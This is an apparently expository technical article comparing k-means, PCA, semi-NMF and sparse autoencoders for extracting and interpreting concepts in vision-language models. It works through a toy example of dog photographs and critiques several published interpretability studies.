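For an exact fit, the L1 norm of the coefficients is therefore at least the length of the vector, and a single atom in the same direction reaches that minimum. Combining atoms at right angles gives a larger norm, just as walking around two sides of a block is longer than cutting across it.

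One might object that an atom for every photograph isn't a fair comparison, because it takes four atoms instead of three. But there is a better dictionary with three as well. Let the atoms point at the plain dog, at an imaginary very black dog (10, 8, 0) and at an imaginary very young puppy (10, 0, 4). The black dog is halfway between the plain dog and the very black one, the puppy is halfway between the plain dog and the very young one, and the black puppy is halfway between the two imaginary dogs. The L1 costs are:

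| | Dog, black and puppy | One atom per photograph | Plain dog, very black dog, very young puppy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dog | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Black dog | 14 | 10.77 | 11.40 |
| Puppy | 12 | 10.20 | 10.39 |
| Black puppy | 16 | 10.95 | 11.79 |
| Total | 52 | 41.92 | 43.58 |

All three dictionaries are exact and non-negative, so banning negative activations doesn't favor the one with separate attributes. The penalty works against that dictionary, because in this example it is lower when the atoms are kinds of dog, each with its own share of "dog" in it, than when they represent blackness or youth alone. The toy example shows that a sparse solution can use few concepts per image without those concepts being simple.

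The example probably overstates the effect for real vectors. "Dog" is by far the largest coordinate in all four photographs, so including it in every atom adds little to the objective. Parekh and colleagues found few shared words among their semi-NMF concepts, which suggests that most of them don't share a large "dog" component. Still, a semi-NMF concept labeled "black dog" may be a direction for blackness, a direction for dogs that are black, or something in between, and the objective alone doesn't determine which.

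### Activations for a new photograph

After the dictionary is finished, a researcher can describe further photographs with it. U stays fixed, and each method has its own rule for turning the photograph's vector *z* into activations:

- K-means finds the nearest centroid and gives it an activation of 1.
- PCA computes v = Uᵀ(z − m), which is one dot product per concept.
- Semi-NMF solves a small version of the original problem, minimising ‖z − Uv‖² + λ‖v‖₁ over all v ≥ 0, again by coordinate descent.

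Suppose that the new photograph shows a dark grey puppy with the vector (10, 3, 2):

| Method | Activations | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means with two centroids | 0 and 1 | (10, 4, 1) | 2 |
| PCA with two axes | 1 and 1 | (10, 3, 2) | 0 |
| Semi-NMF with dog, black and puppy, λ = 1 | 9.5, 2.5 and 1.5 | (9.5, 2.5, 1.5) | 0.75 |

K-means represents the grey puppy as a black dog of average age. PCA represents it exactly, as somewhat blacker and younger than the mean. The penalty makes all the semi-NMF activations half a unit too low, so they are better for comparing photographs than as exact amounts.

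Parekh and colleagues sometimes showed three concepts per photograph for k-means, as they did for the other methods, by taking the three nearest centroids. This makes the displays comparable, but k-means assigns the photograph only to the nearest cluster, and the other two are just the next closest. For a photograph of a black puppy, the three might be "black dog", "black dog on grass" and "dark brown dog", with nothing about its age.

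With PCA, the activations change in proportion to the vector. If the colour coordinate of the new photograph moves from 1.9 to 2.1, its colour activation moves from −0.1 to 0.1. With k-means, the same small change switches the photograph from one cluster to the other. Semi-NMF activations change gradually but are zero below a threshold, and when two concept vectors point in similar directions, a high activation for one lowers the other. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) suggests that this non-linear step, which k-means and NMF have and PCA lacks, may be essential for extracting good concepts. This conjecture is plausible because whether a photograph contains a cat is closer to a yes-or-no question than to a position on a scale.

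None of these computations is demanding for a single word, but semi-NMF is hard to run on much larger collections because it has to keep every vector's activations in memory while it learns. For this reason, *DUNE* (2026), a paper on separating the several meanings of single neurons, had to limit semi-NMF to a sample of 400,000 tokens.

### Choosing the number of concepts

None of the three methods determines K, the number of concepts. Adding concepts to the dictionary lets the squared error fall further, down to zero when there are as many centroids as photographs, so K can't be chosen by minimizing the error. In the toy example, the k-means errors for one to four centroids are 20, 4, 2 and 0. Many people would choose two centroids because the error falls much more slowly after that, and they would miss the puppies.

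Parekh and colleagues looked at how the semi-NMF error on the training images fell as K grew for the target tokens "dog", "bus", "train" and "cat". They chose K = 20 because it was generally the smallest number at which the error was at most half its value at K = 0, and they used it for all other target tokens too.

With no concepts, UV is zero, and the error is the sum of the squares of the numbers in Z. So the 20 concepts leave up to about half of that total unexplained. Some of the remainder may be noise or details of the caption's grammar, and some may be facts about dogs that would need more concepts.

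The error at K = 0 also includes the part that all the vectors share, which can make the halving rule stop too early. The squares in the toy matrix add up to 440, and a single concept at the mean reduces the error to 20, a drop of more than 95%. The rule would therefore stop at K = 1 with the concept "dog" and find neither colour nor age. Measuring the error from the mean would avoid this. The shared part evidently makes up less of the real vectors, since a single concept wasn't enough to halve their error. But the rule could still give too small a K for a word whose vectors are all very similar.

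The exact number of concepts, K, doesn't seem to matter much within a reasonable range. Parekh and colleagues also tried 10, 30 and 50 concepts for "dog" and "cat". The concepts matched new photographs slightly less well only when the dictionary was very small, and they shared fewer words as K increased. The main drawback of a large K is that a person needs more time to look through the results. K must also stay well below the number of photographs, which could become a problem for rare words. With 20 concepts, "dog" has about 185 photographs per concept, while "baby" has about 42.

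Shafran and colleagues explored different levels of detail by starting with up to 400 features and then applying semi-NMF again to the features themselves. Features for specific topics, such as JavaScript and Python, combined into broader ones, such as programming. A researcher could do the same with a vision-language model to see whether 50 narrow dog concepts group into a few broad ones, such as colour, age and setting.

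### Starting points and repeated runs

K-means can give a poor result even on four points. If the algorithm starts with two of the toy photographs as its centroids, there are six possible pairs. Four of them lead to the division by colour, which has an error of 4. The other two pairs, the plain dog with the puppy and the black dog with the black puppy, lead to the division by age, which has an error of 16. The algorithm stops at this worse division because every photograph is already closest to the centroid of its own cluster. A random starting pair therefore gives the worse division one time in three.

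The usual remedy is to run k-means from several starts and keep the result with the lowest error. It also helps to choose better starting points. k-means++, the default in scikit-learn, tends to pick starting centroids that are far apart. In its basic form, it draws each new centroid with a probability proportional to the squared distance from the nearest one already chosen. In the toy example, this reduces the risk of the wrong division from one in three to one in ten.

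Semi-NMF has a more severe form of the same problem. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms* (2014) proves that semi-NMF without a penalty is NP-hard even for a single concept, so no known algorithm finds the best solution quickly in every case. For some matrices a best solution doesn't exist, because the error keeps falling towards a limit that no pair of matrices reaches. The CoX-LMM objective always has a best solution, since the limit on U and the penalty on V stop both from growing indefinitely. But coordinate descent may not find it, because the method guarantees only a solution that small changes can't improve.

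The starting values therefore influence which concepts semi-NMF finds. Ding and colleagues start from a k-means clustering and add 0.2 to every activation. Otherwise, activations that start at zero would stay there, because the update only multiplies each activation by a factor. Shafran and colleagues start from random numbers.

PCA has no starting point and, as *DUNE* notes, gives the same result every time on the same data. But a slight change in the data can change the result a lot. If age moved the toy vectors by 4 units, as colour does, the two variances would be equal, and any two perpendicular axes in that plane would fit the data equally well. Adding one photograph could then change the first axis from "black" to "black and young". In a real dictionary, many of the later components probably have similar variances, so their order and direction are not very reliable.

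As a general check for this, *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends repeating the extraction with different random seeds, matching up the concepts from each pair of runs and reporting how similar they are. The same check works with random halves of the photographs. If "black dog" appears in all five runs and "dog next to a cat" in only one, the first is a much better basis for a claim about the model.

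### Comparisons of the methods

The most systematic comparison of these factorisations is from 2023 and concerns image classifiers, so for vision-language models it is mostly of historical interest. Fel and colleagues applied PCA, k-means and ordinary NMF to the second-to-last layer of three networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection: EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2. They used ten classes with 16,000 images each. The results for ResNet50 were:

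| Measure | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Share of activations that are zero (higher is better) | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Change in concepts between subsets of the data (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Distance between the original and reconstructed distributions (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Distance of reconstructions from real activations (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

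PCA had the lowest reconstruction error in all three networks, as expected from a theorem that no other method with the same number of concepts can fit the centred data more closely. But every image activated every concept, and the concepts changed considerably between subsets of the images. K-means produced very stable concepts and assigned only one to each image, but it had the worst reconstruction error. NMF reconstructed the activations almost as well as PCA and was nearly as stable as k-means. Fel and colleagues judged it the best compromise and used it for the rest of their work.

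Their preference for NMF applies only partly to the residual stream. One of their complaints about PCA is that it can reconstruct negative activations in a layer where they are impossible, but activations in the residual stream can be negative. They also didn't include semi-NMF, which has more freedom than NMF because its concept vectors are unrestricted. PCA's instability is more likely to be a general problem, for the reason the toy example shows.

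*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, reports further evidence against PCA from language models. PCA did worse than most other methods on a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering a model's output with them, although it did well in some tests of where a model stores a concept. The survey recommends PCA mainly as a baseline. It also reports that semi-NMF competes with sparse autoencoders in small evaluations such as the one by Shafran and colleagues. Large, systematic comparisons are still scarce.

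For DePALM, Parekh and colleagues also concluded that semi-NMF gave the best balance, although k-means described new photographs about as well. They objected to k-means mainly because its concepts were too similar to each other.

### Why Khayatan and colleagues used k-means

A year later, four of the same researchers switched to k-means for their study of fine-tuning. Khayatan and colleagues kept 20 concepts per word and said they chose k-means because it is simple and allows easy arithmetic on the clusters. Both reasons are practical, and neither is that k-means finds better concepts.

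The arithmetic works because every centroid is an average of real vectors. To get from concept *i* to concept *j*, they subtract one centroid from the other:

s_ij = u_j − u_i

In the toy example with K = 2, the difference between the centroids is (10, 4, 1) − (10, 0, 1) = (0, 4, 0). The shared "dog" part and the average age cancel, leaving the direction for "black", with the right length to turn a typical non-black dog into a typical black one. So the similarity of the centroids isn't a problem here, although it is a drawback for someone who wants to read them as separate concepts. PCA and semi-NMF would also provide a direction for "black", but of a standard length, so the researcher would have to work out how far to move along it and, with PCA, check its sign.

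One-hot activations are also convenient for following concepts through fine-tuning. Because every photograph belongs to exactly one concept, a researcher can take all the photographs in a cluster and average the changes in their vectors. With semi-NMF, a photograph of a black puppy would count partly towards several concepts, and the researcher would need a rule for dividing it among them.

Subtracting one centroid from the other isolates a concept only if the two groups of photographs differ, on average, in that concept alone. Without the black puppy, the best division into two clusters has the centroids (10, 0, 1) and (10, 4, 0), and their difference is (0, 4, −1). Adding this difference to a dog's vector makes the dog blacker and also slightly older, because the only black dog left is an adult.

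## Sparse autoencoders compared with clusters

K-means describes each vector with one concept, and semi-NMF describes it with a few of 20. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is a small neural network, uses perhaps 20 to a few hundred concepts from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers usually train an SAE on vectors from many kinds of images and text, not just those for one word such as "dog".

### How a sparse autoencoder works

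An SAE takes in one vector at a time and outputs an approximation of it in three steps:

1. The encoder subtracts a learned bias *b* and multiplies the result by a matrix E, which gives one number per concept.
2. A sparsity rule σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The rest are the activations.
3. The decoder multiplies each concept vector by its activation, adds up the results and adds *b* back.

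In the notation used so far, with *z* for the vector and *v* for its activations, this is

v = σ(E(z − b))

ẑ = Uv + b

The columns of the decoder matrix U are the concept vectors. Papers usually write W_enc and W_dec for E and U, and many use *z* for the activations, which can make formulas harder to compare. Papers also call an SAE's concepts features, latents or neurons.

Training adjusts E, U and *b* together to reduce the reconstruction error ‖z − ẑ‖². The two common sparsity rules are L1 and top-k. The L1 rule replaces negative numbers with zero and adds the penalty λ‖v‖₁ to the error. This is nearly the CoX-LMM objective, and it also makes the activations too low. The top-k rule keeps the *k* largest numbers and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) explain in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* that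 top-k training often includes an extra loss term to bring concepts that have never been active into use.

Suppose a toy SAE has the concepts dog, black, white and puppy, no bias, and an encoder that measures how far a vector points along each concept. For the black puppy, (10, 4, 2), the encoder gives 10, 4, −4 and 2. Setting the −4 to zero gives an exact reconstruction. Top-k with *k* = 2 keeps only dog and black, so the output is (10, 4, 0), without the puppy component. K-means is stricter still, because only one concept may be active and its activation must be 1.

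A bias equal to the mean dog, (10, 2, 1), would solve this problem for the black puppy. Subtracting it leaves (0, 2, 1), which black and puppy reproduce exactly. But this works only if every vector is for "dog". In an SAE trained on all kinds of words, the bias is close to an average over all of them, so some of the *k* active concepts have to represent "dog".

### The difference in scale

*Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* uses an existing SAE for LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a vision-language model from 2024. Its size shows how far it is from a dictionary for one word:

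| | CoX-LMM dictionary for "dog" | SAE for LLaVA-NeXT-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the vectors | The position that predicts "dog", once per image | Image patches and text tokens of any content |
| Concepts | 20 | 131,072 |
| Numbers in the dictionary | About 82,000 | About 540 million |
| Activations for a new vector | Found by solving a small optimisation problem | Computed in one pass through the encoder |

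An SAE's single pass saves a lot of time when the dictionary is large. *DACO* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, CVPR 2026) timed both approaches while a vision-language model generated text. A solver that found sparse activations for a fixed dictionary of about 15,000 concepts took 0.077 seconds per token, and an SAE encoder took 0.0017 seconds, about 45 times less. For a single word's dictionary of only 20 concepts, the solver needs little computation, so speed is no reason to prefer an SAE.

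The encoder is fast because it only estimates the activations, using the same matrix for every vector. Its estimates can therefore be worse than the best activations for the same dictionary, especially for vectors unlike those in its training data.

### What SAEs find in vision-language models

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE concepts are more specific than the model's own neurons. They trained SAEs with *k* = 20 on the CLIP image encoder's summary vectors for ImageNet photographs, one vector per image. The dictionaries had 1 to 64 times as many concepts as the vectors had coordinates. Some of the SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, in which the first few per cent of the dictionary must also reconstruct the vector on its own.

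Their monosemanticity score measures how similar the images are that activate a concept:

MS = Σ a_n a_m s_nm / Σ a_n a_m

The sums run over all pairs of different images. The activations *a* are rescaled from 0 to 1, and s_nm is the cosine similarity between the two images' embeddings from DINOv2, a separate image model. The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. With that formula, a concept that is inactive on most images could never score near 1. The published scores reach 1.00, so they presumably come from the version above.

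People who were shown the top images for two neurons picked the higher-scoring set as more focused in 79% of 1,000 comparisons. Their agreement with the score was 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and 94% when they differed by more than 0.8.

The best original neuron scored 0.01 in every layer tested. In top-k SAEs with no more concepts than the layer has neurons, the best concept scored 0.57 to 0.73, and in the widest SAEs it scored 1.00. These figures describe only the best concept in each dictionary, and a wider dictionary has more chances to contain a very good one. A concept that is active on only two near-identical photographs would also score close to 1. The original neurons are at a disadvantage because they are at least partly active on almost every image, so unrelated pairs of images count toward their scores. The comparison at equal width is still good evidence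 that SAEs can isolate specific visual concepts, but it doesn't measure how many of their concepts are useful.

For a k-means cluster, the score would be the average similarity between its images, so clusters and SAEs would be easy to compare. However, Pach and colleagues compare SAEs mainly with the original neurons and with each other. The concepts they find also come from the image encoder, before the connector, so multiplying them by the unembedding matrix doesn't give meaningful words.

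The SAE for LLaVA-NeXT-8B is at layer 24 of the language model, and up to 256 of its concepts can be active at each position. For each of the first 5,000 concepts, the researchers collected the five images and the five texts with the highest average activation. A larger model, LLaVA-72B, generated one description for the images and one for the texts. A concept counted as multimodal if its two descriptions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 according to both CLIP and ALIGN, another model that matches images with text.

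Of the 5,000 concepts, 2,291 were textual, 470 visual and 132 multimodal, which leaves about 2,100 without a usable description. The multimodal count would be 223 at a threshold of 0.7 and 23 at 0.9, so the small number is weak evidence that the model represents images and words separately.

The paper reports an improvement of "up to 45%" in the quality of visual concepts over an earlier method for describing the same SAE. It measured quality by how often a description ranked among the best matches for its own images. Averaged over cut-offs from first place to the top five, this rate rose from 22% to 67% when measured with ALIGN, a gain of 45 percentage points. But the earlier method described 1,391 visual concepts, and the new one only 470. If the first-place rates measured with CLIP, 15% and 45%, apply to these totals, each method described about 210 concepts correctly. The new method seems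 better at leaving out poor descriptions, but it doesn't clearly find more good ones.

A full run took about 30 hours on two high-end graphics cards. Describing all 131,072 concepts at the same rate would take about a month. A person can look through 20 dog concepts in an afternoon, which is an advantage of the small dictionary.

Liao and colleagues studied another weakness, which is that a visual concept can be active on scattered patches. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model from 2025, one SAE concept was active on a park bench but also on patches of grass. The researchers grouped neighbouring patches that attend to each other into regions and added two penalties to the training loss. The first encourages concepts to specialise in different regions. The second encourages a concept to cover a whole region by penalising the square root of the sum of its squared activations there. For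 a total activation of 4, this penalty is 2 if the activation is spread evenly over four patches and 4 if it is all on one patch.

These penalties brought modest gains. The overlap between image regions and their best-matching concepts at layer 15 rose from 0.516 to 0.594, where 1 is a perfect match. The share of concepts with matching descriptions for images and text rose by 4.3% at layer 5, although the penalties applied only to image patches. The SAE still explained over 99% of the variance in the vectors. But near-perfect reconstruction evidently doesn't guarantee clean visual concepts, since standard SAEs were also much less specific for images than for text, with average monosemanticity scores of 0.49 and 0.87 at layer 15.

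### Starting an SAE from known concepts

An ordinary SAE starts from random numbers, and its concepts have no names when training ends. Luo and colleagues instead started from a dictionary of 15,661 named concepts, such as "bus", "refusal" and "weapon". They took the names from WordNet, a database of English words, and retrieved matching and non-matching image-caption pairs for each concept. They computed each concept vector as the difference between the model's average vectors for the two groups, scaled it to length 1, and used the results as the initial columns of the SAE's decoder. They report that this works better than a random start for both L1 and top-k SAEs.

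Training can change what a column represents, so one that began as "bus" may no longer represent buses. They therefore label the columns again after training, but only as desirable, undesirable or neither. They average the vectors of the most relevant desirable concepts, do the same for the undesirable ones, and label each column by its cosine distance to the two averages. These labels are enough for their goal of making models refuse harmful requests, but they wouldn't show a researcher which column represents black dogs. Comparing each column with all 15,661 named vectors might, at least for concepts with a dictionary entry.

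On one safety benchmark, the SAE raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 0.442 to 0.990, while direct use of the named dictionary raised it to 0.771. The gap may not come from the dictionaries alone, because the SAE method also strengthens desirable concepts, whereas the direct method only removes undesirable ones.

### Direct comparisons with k-means

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, used k-means and an SAE to detect labelled concepts in CLIP, such as "car", "wood" and "dog". They divided the patch vectors into 1,000 clusters and, for each labelled concept, chose the centroid that detected it best on validation images. They did the same with the SAE's concepts. To decide whether a concept was present in an image, they used either its highest activation on any patch or its average over all patches. The F1 score, which combines missed detections and false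 alarms into one number, is 1 for a perfect detector:

| F1 score | COCO (objects) | OpenSurfaces (materials) | Pascal (objects and parts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, highest patch | 0.701 | 0.533 | 0.786 |
| SAE, highest patch | 0.578 | 0.479 | 0.668 |
| K-means, average of patches | 0.543 | 0.469 | 0.614 |
| SAE, average of patches | 0.579 | 0.485 | 0.670 |

K-means is clearly ahead with the highest patch, and the SAE is slightly ahead with the average. With the better rule for each method, k-means wins on all three datasets. But Goldberg and colleagues didn't set out to compare the two methods, and the conditions were unequal. They fitted k-means on their own training images and chose the best of six layers for each concept, whereas they used an SAE that others had already trained at a single layer, 92% of the way through the network. Choosing a better layer for each concept might have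 helped the SAE too.

This k-means also differs slightly from the method Khayatan and colleagues used. The activation here is the dot product of a patch vector with a centroid, so every patch has a graded activation for all 1,000 concepts. The result shows that centroids detect common objects well and that any evaluation of SAEs should include k-means as a baseline. The labels are too coarse to show whether centroids are better at separating black dogs from brown ones.

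In May 2026, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, compared the methods in ResNet50, an older image classifier, and chose bisecting k-means. This version starts with all vectors in one cluster and keeps splitting clusters in two. They used eight times as many concepts as each layer has channels and measured the length of the reconstruction error relative to the length of the original vector:

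| Relative error (lower is better) | Six earlier layers | Layer 4.0 | Layer 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisecting k-means | 0.37–0.69 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| SAE | 1.25–1.90 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

Replacing every vector with zeros would give an error of 1. The SAEs did worse than that in six of the eight layers, so something probably went wrong in their training. They may have had too little data. The dataset had 50,000 vectors per layer, while the same researchers trained each SAE on 500 million image patches in their separate work on CLIP. In the last two layers, where the SAEs worked, they had a lower error than the clusters.

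The researchers also obtained activations differently for the two methods. They used the SAE's own encoder, but for the centroids they solved a separate optimisation problem for each vector, so that a vector could be a weighted sum of many centroids. K-means therefore supplied a dictionary for sparse coding instead of assigning each vector to one cluster. At layer 4.2, their sparsity figures imply about 105 active centroids and about 140 active SAE concepts per vector. That layer has 16,384 centroids, about one for every three vectors in the dataset, so many centroids must be close to individual examples.

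The comparison is therefore weak evidence about well-trained SAEs. Kim and colleagues' better argument for clusters is that a centroid is an average of real vectors and a person can check it by looking at the nearest examples. They still used SAEs for their work on CLIP, where one concept responded to the number three. The evidence was a picture of three round objects, one of two dogs and a person, and one of a ball with the digit 3 on it. A dictionary for the word "dog" could at most find groups of three dogs.

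### Different runs, different concepts

If two SAEs trained on the same vectors from different random starts learn different concepts, it is hard to claim that either dictionary shows how the model represents dogs. Semi-NMF and k-means also depend on their starting points, but an SAE has far more concepts to learn, and many more different dictionaries can give a similar reconstruction error.

Kim and colleagues cite the archetypal SAE, a 2025 variant, as a remedy for unstable dictionaries that also makes concepts easier to interpret. It requires every concept vector to lie in the convex hull of the data, meaning that each must be a weighted average of real vectors, as in convex NMF. This keeps concepts out of parts of the space where there are no data and leaves fewer ways for two runs to differ.

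The restriction also limits which directions can be concepts. In the toy example, every weighted average of the four dogs has a dog coordinate of 10, so "black dog" is allowed but the pure direction "black", (0, 1, 0), isn't. Subtracting the mean first solves this, because the average of the black dog and the black puppy is then (0, 2, 0), which is purely "black". A researcher who wants attributes that apply to any dog should therefore subtract the mean before using this kind of restriction.

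Starting from named concepts, as in DACO, might also help, since every run then begins with the same decoder. Neither remedy proves that the resulting concepts are the model's own, because a constraint or a fixed start can make every run agree on the same arbitrary answer. A concept such as "black dog" has to recur across runs and also pass tests on new images.

### Concepts that form curves

The other main objection is that some concepts, like the days of the week, which form a circle, may not be single directions. Which way a dog faces might be another example. As the dog turns all the way around, its vector might trace a loop.

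Suppose the loop is a circle of radius 1 in two coordinates. If each vector has only one active concept and there are four evenly spaced concept directions, the squared error is largest halfway between two directions, where it is 0.5. This maximum falls to 0.15 with eight directions and 0.04 with sixteen. If two concepts may be active, four directions reproduce the whole circle exactly, but adding more directions still lowers the L1 penalty. An SAE with room for thousands of concepts may therefore split the loop into many narrow ones, such as "facing left" and "facing slightly left". Each would look like a sensible concept, but the list would not show that together they form a circle.

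This is a serious problem for anyone who counts SAE concepts or treats each as a basic unit of the model. K-means would have the same problem because it would place its centroids around the same loop. To look for such curves, a researcher can take a group of concepts with similar vectors, collect the images that activate any of them, and plot those images' original vectors with PCA. If the points form a ring, the group is probably one concept with many values.

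### When to use which

A small dictionary is the better tool for studying what a model represents about dogs when it writes "dog". It needs a few thousand vectors and minutes of computation, none of its concepts are used to tell dogs from buses, and a person can inspect all of it. It's also easier to refit from new random starts, which helps catch unstable concepts.

An SAE is better when the researcher doesn't know in advance which word matters, or when the concept applies to many words, as the number three does. It can also detect dogs that the caption never mentions. It needs a single pass, so it is practical for monitoring millions of inputs.

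The practical obstacle is finding a suitable SAE. Goldberg and colleagues note that only a few are public, each tied to one model and one layer, and that training them at scale is expensive. Smaller ones are manageable, since Pach and colleagues ran their experiments on a single graphics card. If an SAE exists for the right layer, a researcher can also run the 3,693 "dog" vectors through it and keep only the concepts whose activations vary most among those photographs. This would give a short list of concepts for "dog", and some of them, such as "black", might be the same ones the model uses for cats.

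## Reading a concept from its most activating images

A concept vector in DePALM is a column of 4,096 numbers, and nobody can tell what it stands for by reading them. Parekh and colleagues interpret it partly through the photographs in which the concept is strongest. For concept *k*, they choose the set of N images that maximises

Σ |v_k(X)|

where v_k(X) is the activation of concept *k* in image X. They set N to 5. In practice, one goes along row *k* of V and takes the five images with the largest absolute values. The images come from the photographs already in Z, so the 20 "dog" concepts together rest on at most 100 pictures, less than 3% of the 3,693.

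In the toy photographs, if the dictionary consists of dog, black and puppy, the top two images for "black" are the black dog and the black puppy. They differ in age, so a person can conclude that the concept is about colour. Someone who saw only the black dog couldn't tell whether the concept meant black dogs or adult dogs.

In the toy dictionary made of a plain dog, a very black dog and a very young puppy, the top two images for "very black dog" are again the black dog and the black puppy, with equal activations. We can tell from the images that both concepts relate to blackness, but not whether a concept's vector is a pure direction for "black" or also contains a large share of "dog".

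The absolute value in the rule makes no difference for semi-NMF, because its activations are never negative. For PCA it can be misleading, because the five images may mix the two ends of an axis, such as black dogs and white dogs, while the concept's words come from only one end. Looking at five images for each sign is better.

### The "dog" concepts

Parekh and colleagues describe eight of the 20 "dog" concepts in detail: hot dogs, black dogs, brown dogs, puppies, dogs at play, dogs next to cats, long hair and herds.

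The vector for "dog" evidently contains information about the rest of the picture, since "cat and dog" isn't a kind of dog. This may be because "A cat and a dog" would have been an equally good caption, which made "cat" a close alternative to "dog".

Top images are also useful in earlier layers, where words are not. When Parekh and colleagues compared dictionaries from different layers, the top images already separated well into concepts in layers before the words began to match. A researcher studying how the model sorts dogs halfway through the network therefore has to rely mainly on top images.

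### Ties under k-means

With k-means, the rule of showing the five most activating images doesn't determine which five to show, because all members of a cluster tie with an activation of 1. With 20 clusters for "dog", a cluster contains about 185 photographs on average, and any five of them satisfy the rule. Khayatan and colleagues use this rule with k-means and don't say how they break ties.

The code has to break the tie. Anyone who repeats the work should check which numbers the public xl-vlms code sorts at this step, because the obvious options select very different images. Sorting a row of ones and zeros may return the cluster's members in the order of the data file. Scikit-learn's k-means also has a *transform* function, which returns each vector's distance to every centroid. Taking the five largest distances would select the photographs farthest from the centroid, which are the worst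 examples of the cluster.

Taking the smallest distances is the natural choice, but it isn't equivalent to taking the largest activations in semi-NMF. Suppose a cluster contains three dogs whose centroid is (10, 4, 0):

| | Dark grey dog (10, 2, 0) | Black dog (10, 4, 0) | Very black dog (10, 6, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means activation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance to the centroid | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Dot product with the centroid | 108 | 116 | 124 |

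Ranking images by distance to the centroid puts the most typical member first, while ranking by dot product puts the blackest dog first, as semi-NMF would with a "black" concept. Showing k-means and semi-NMF concepts side by side could therefore make the k-means concepts look more ordinary only because their images were ranked differently. Five random members of the cluster would represent its variety more fairly, and they are easy to draw because k-means assigns each image to one cluster.

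### Finding the concept within the picture

Five whole photographs leave open which part of each one matters. For LLaVA, Parekh and colleagues narrow this down with a saliency map, which colours the picture according to how well each region matches the concept. The calculation takes three steps:

1. Take the residual-stream vectors of all 576 visual tokens, one per image patch, at the layer the concept came from.
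2. Compute the inner product of the concept vector with each of them.
3. Arrange the 576 results in a 24 by 24 grid and enlarge it to the size of the picture.

Red marks high values and blue marks low ones. LLaVA's image encoder divides a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, and each value covers one square. Enlarging the grid makes the map look smooth but adds no detail. The same calculation wouldn't give a map for DePALM, because its 10 visual tokens don't correspond to particular places in the picture.

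The method takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the vectors. It could show, for instance, whether a "black dog" concept matches the dog or the black sofa under it. Parekh and colleagues show maps for two "dog" concepts but don't measure how accurate the maps are.

The maps are best treated as rough guides. The concept comes from vectors at a caption position, and Shukor and Cord found that text and visual tokens stay in separate regions of the space, so the inner products may be meaningful only relative to each other, not as amounts of the concept. By layer 31, attention has also mixed information from earlier patches into later ones, so a patch of grass shown in red could contain information about the dog beside it.

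Inner products with a k-means centroid can also be high for patches that match only part of the concept. The toy centroid for black dogs, (10, 4, 1), gives 100 for a patch with the vector (10, 0, 0) and 116 for one with (10, 4, 0), so the map would highlight any dog. Subtracting the centroid for non-black dogs first leaves (0, 4, 0), which gives 0 and 16, so the map would highlight only what is black.

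### A check by hand

Parekh and colleagues also tested whether four DePALM concepts responded only to what their labels described. They went through 160 test photographs and marked by hand which ones showed a hot dog, a black dog, a brown or orange dog, or a bulldog. For each concept, they then collected the photographs with an activation above half of the concept's maximum on the test images. If the highest activation was 8, for example, every photograph above 4 counted. The score is the share of these photographs that truly show the concept:

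| Concept | Share that show it | Other images that activated it |
|---|---|---|
| Hot dog | 100% | None |
| Black dog | 93.3% | Not described |
| Brown or orange dog | 76% | Some dark-coloured dogs |
| Bulldog | 50% | Toy and stuffed dogs |

They call this share specificity, but most statisticians would call it precision. It counts false alarms but not misses, so a "black dog" concept that responded strongly to one black dog and to none of the others would score 100%.

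The percentages are based on small numbers of images. Parekh and colleagues don't report the numbers, but 93.3% requires at least 15 photographs. If the score was 14 out of 15, one more mistake would have lowered it to 87%. The 50% for bulldogs is better than it looks, because bulldogs are probably a small minority of the test photographs, and a random selection would contain far fewer than half.

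Parekh and colleagues suggest that prominent or distinctive kinds of image get their own concept, while rarer kinds may have to share one. The four results fit this idea, but the researchers chose these kinds because they already knew the dictionary had concepts for them. The other 16 concepts could match a single kind of image less closely.

### What five images can hide

A person can sometimes see from the top images that a concept is mixed. For example, the top images for "bulldog" included toy dogs. In *NeuroInspect* (2023), a study of image classifiers, the top images of a single neuron also pointed to several concepts with little in common. But the top images and words for "brown dog" did not show that the concept also responded to dark dogs.

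Suppose the five images were a random sample of the strongly activating ones. With 76% of those showing a brown dog, the chance that all five do is 0.76 to the fifth power, or 25%. For a concept whose name fits only 50% of its strongly activating images, the chance that it fits all five is 3%. Real top images are probably purer than a random sample, so a concept as mixed as "brown dog" could easily look pure in its top five. With 20 random images instead of five, the chance that all of them show a brown dog would be 0.4%.

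Looking at more of the top images may not help if a concept activates strongly on one thing and moderately on another. If 40 bulldogs had activations between 6 and 8 and 40 toy dogs had activations between 3 and 5, the top 40 images would all be bulldogs. There is some reason to focus on strong activations, since Goldberg and colleagues found that the highest patch activation detected concepts better than the average when they used k-means. But a researcher who uses the activations of all 3,693 photographs also needs to know what the moderate ones mean.

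Automatic scores can also miss what a direction responds to beyond its top images. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) rates a direction by the average similarity between its top images. A direction that responds most strongly to brown dogs and more weakly to dark dogs would get the same score as one that responds only to brown dogs.

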